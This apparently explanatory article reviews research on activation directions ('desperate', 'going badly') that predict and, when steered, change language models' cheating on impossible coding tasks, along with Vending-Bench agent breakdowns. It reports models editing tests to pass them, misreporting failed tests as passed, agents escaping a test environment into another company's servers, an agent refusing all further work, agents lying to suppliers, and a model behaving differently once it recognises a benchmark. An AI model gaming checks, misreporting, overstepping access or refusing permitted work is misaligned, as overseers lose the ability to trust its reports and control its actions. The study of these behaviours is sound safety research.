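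To test whether such a state causes cheating or merely accompanies it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes:

h_new = h + α × |h| × v/|v|

Here |h| is the length of h, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. With α = −0.25, the example changes from (3, 4) to (3, 2.75). If the model then cheats less, the direction influences cheating, at least at that strength. The experimenters also need to steer along random directions, because any large enough push can disrupt a model.

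A state of this kind is just one way the context can affect the next action, not a separate memory of past failures.

### The "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) applies this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and the researchers used its activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. As one check, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who had taken a painkiller. As the dose became dangerous, the model's activations projected more strongly onto the "afraid" direction and less strongly onto the "calm" direction.

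The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one task, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The projection onto the "desperate" direction was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It rose sharply when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because of a regularity in the tests, and fell after the shortcut passed them.

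Steering showed that the association was at least partly causal. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating, while adding "calm" reduced it. Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating and produced visible outbursts, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating by as much, but the written reasoning sometimes remained composed and methodical, so someone who read only the transcript could miss the change.

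Anthropic cautions that these results don't show whether the model feels anything. They also don't show a lasting mood, because the emotion directions mainly reflected what was relevant to the text the model was reading or about to write. When it wrote a story, they followed the character's emotions. The "desperate" projection rose with failed tests, but it also rose in a long programming session when the model noticed that it was using up its token budget.

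### A direction for tasks that are going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a state tied more closely to the progress of the work. They had three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, each write short passages about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a damaged backup. In some passages the work advanced, and in others repeated attempts failed. None of the passages involved cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional language and any direct statement of how the work was going. The researchers used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of passage as a "going badly" direction.

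To check whether the direction responds to failures in the record, the researchers showed each model the output of a failed test, then a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The projection onto the direction rose with the number of failures up to about ten, then levelled off. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect. This is good evidence that the direction does respond to failures, since the stated number of failures was the only thing that changed.

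The researchers next compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated on impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench with 48 in which it failed honestly. They aligned the cheating runs at the first change to the tests, and the honest runs at the turn when cheating typically began. Projections below are percentages of the length of the activations.

| Measure | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|
| Change over the ten turns before this point | 3.8% → 6.1% | up 0.2 points |
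| Average over the last three turns of the run | 0.8% | 5.6% |

The two groups began to separate about five turns before the cheating. In 85% of the cheating runs, the projection was higher in the last three turns before cheating than ten to twenty turns earlier. The size of this rise distinguished cheating from honest runs with an AUROC of 0.77.

The absolute level was a poor warning of cheating, because 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret the state as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no fixed threshold that triggers it.

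Part of the rise might also be a result of the model already considering whether to cheat. The projection peaked just after the first change to the tests, when the model was reasoning about files it had been instructed to leave alone. Projections onto the directions for guilt, shame and remorse also rose before cheating.

### What steering did to cheating

Steering gives stronger evidence. On one impossible task, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs without steering. Subtracting the "going badly" direction reduced this to 83% at a strength of 0.125, 39% at 0.25, 10% at 0.375 and zero at 0.5. On a second task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs without steering, adding the direction raised the rate to 75% at 0.125 and 87% at 0.25.

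The researchers compared several directions on the first task, subtracting each at a strength of 0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | no change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

The nostalgia direction, which has no obvious connection with programming, lowered cheating by 14 points, so a small part of the effect may not depend on which direction is used. The "going badly" direction lowered cheating by 58 points, far too much to explain that way.

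Although the passages contained no emotional words, emotion seems to be an important part of the direction. The researchers split the direction into a combination of 53 emotion directions and a remainder. Subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while subtracting the remainder at the same strength reduced it only to 70%. The result therefore partly matches Anthropic's finding, but with a blend of negative emotions instead of desperation alone.

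At a steering strength of 0.25, the model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other. In runs without cheating, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. When it did cheat, it started later, at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45. Some of the reduction in cheating may therefore have occurred because runs ended before the model started to cheat, and testing with a higher limit would show how much. Continuing to submit fixes wasn't ideal either, because the model had good evidence that the task was impossible. The best action was to report the conflict and stop.

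Stronger steering made the model misread its results. In 13 of 20 runs at a strength of 0.5, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed when the message it had just received showed that the test had failed. Among runs without cheating, the model mentioned the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to rejections at a strength of 0.25, but in only 10% at 0.5. An agent steered this strongly avoids cheating only because it no longer detects its failures.

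The experimental pushes were also much larger than the natural change. In the ten turns before cheating, the projection rose by 2.3% of the activations' length, about a tenth of a 25% push. The researchers conclude that natural variation in this direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating. However, they steered only one layer, which may understate the effect of a state spread over many layers.

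The study changed the reported number of failures and measured the direction, and separately changed the direction and measured cheating. It did not test the full causal chain by adding failures to the record of an otherwise identical run and counting how often the model then cheated.

### Different results in other models

Gemma mostly resembled Qwen, with smaller effects, but GPT-OSS did not. The table shows the share of runs with cheating in each model.

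| Model and task | No steering | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first impossible task | 97% | 39% | not tested |
| Gemma, impossible task | 42% | 20% | 56% |
| Gemma, business document | 35% | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS, contest problem | 19% | 4% | 17% |

In the business task, a reviewer rejected everything Gemma submitted, and Gemma could access a competitor's finished document. Neither change from steering was statistically clear. The instructions did not clearly forbid using the document, and the model's reasoning showed little sign that it considered this cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the steering direction affects cheating only when a model recognises it as cheating. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task.

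GPT-OSS worked on contest problems that could be solved honestly, but it also had access to a forbidden function that returned the answer. In one run, after 23 failures, it wrote, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". Its projection didn't rise before the cheating and was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, even though the quote sounds like the same pattern.

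The steering result for GPT-OSS is also weak evidence. One random direction left its cheating rate unchanged, but another lowered it to 1 run in 146, less than the "going badly" direction did. The second random direction also tripled the length of the model's output and raised its honest success rate to 60%, so more reasoning may have reduced the cheating. The effect of the "going badly" direction on this model was not specific by the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

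The paper also cites an incident that OpenAI described in August 2026, in which agents attempting a very hard cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into another company's servers. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues think such behaviour is most likely late in long runs of failure. Their own experiments tested three models with 20 to 31 billion parameters on one or two tasks each, so they support this view only indirectly.

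### Breakdowns in a simulated business

A longer task gives an agent more time to recover from a failure, but also more time to build on a mistaken reaction. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had nine models run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order goods by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages, with the agent keeping the latest 30,000 tokens in context and using tools to save notes.

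Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with average assets of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Most breakdowns began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. The agent read the expected arrival date in an email and tried to stock the machine that morning, but failed because the goods had not arrived. Waiting a few hours or checking the stock again would have solved the problem, but the agents often concluded that something serious had happened.

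In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a crime and refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily demands for a refund, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its money. In a run with o3-mini, the agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its next action in prose instead of calling the tool.

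The agents could recover but rarely did. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, then spent more than 800 messages mostly on complaints and stories about itself. It eventually inferred from the date of an email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it began selling again.

In most of these runs, the false belief came before the despairing language, so calming the agent without correcting the belief would not have been enough. Once a run had derailed, the agent's own messages about failure may have kept it off course, much as recorded mistakes led to new ones in simpler tasks. Backlund and Petersson did not edit the messages to test this.

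### Was a full context to blame?

A simpler explanation would be that the models broke down as their contexts filled up. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the day its context reached the 30,000-token limit.

| Model | Sales stopped | Context full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | day 86 | day 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | day 71 | day 57 |
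| GPT-4o | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | day 50 | day 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | day 35 | day 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 25 | day 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 15 | day 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 8 | day 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, which they take as evidence that a growing context can't fully explain the breakdowns. But that figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even the higher figure doesn't show that a full context caused the breakdowns, because a model that does less each day both fills its context later and takes longer to run into trouble.

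The timing supports their conclusion better than the correlation does. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the context was full, when it could no longer grow. A full context could still do harm if the sliding window drops something the agent needs. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context limit, which is evidence against lost information being the main cause. Each setting had only five runs, and the results varied widely.

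### Current models

Andon Labs, where Backlund and Petersson did this work, has since released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. It lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had turned $500 into an average of $15,515, and Claude Opus 5 into $11,182. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, with no sign of decline.

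Long runs therefore don't inevitably lead to breakdowns. The scores don't show whether current models react better to failure or just make fewer of the mistakes that set off the earlier breakdowns. Giving each model the same misleading delivery date would help separate the two explanations.

Andon Labs' more recent concern is dishonesty. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. In one run, a supplier refused Claude Opus 5.5 a discount, and the agent then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices. This lie followed a setback, but nobody has tested whether setbacks make such lies more common. Agents don't need a failing business to lie, since GPT-6 Sol lied and earned an average of $14,428.

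Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, responded to setbacks with suspicion. According to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026), the model recognised the vending-machine benchmark and came only 12th. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. These are signs of excessive caution, but the report describes no breakdown.

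Recognising a test can also change how often a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate on an artificial test like ImpossibleBench will be weak evidence of how the newest models behave after repeated failures in ordinary work.
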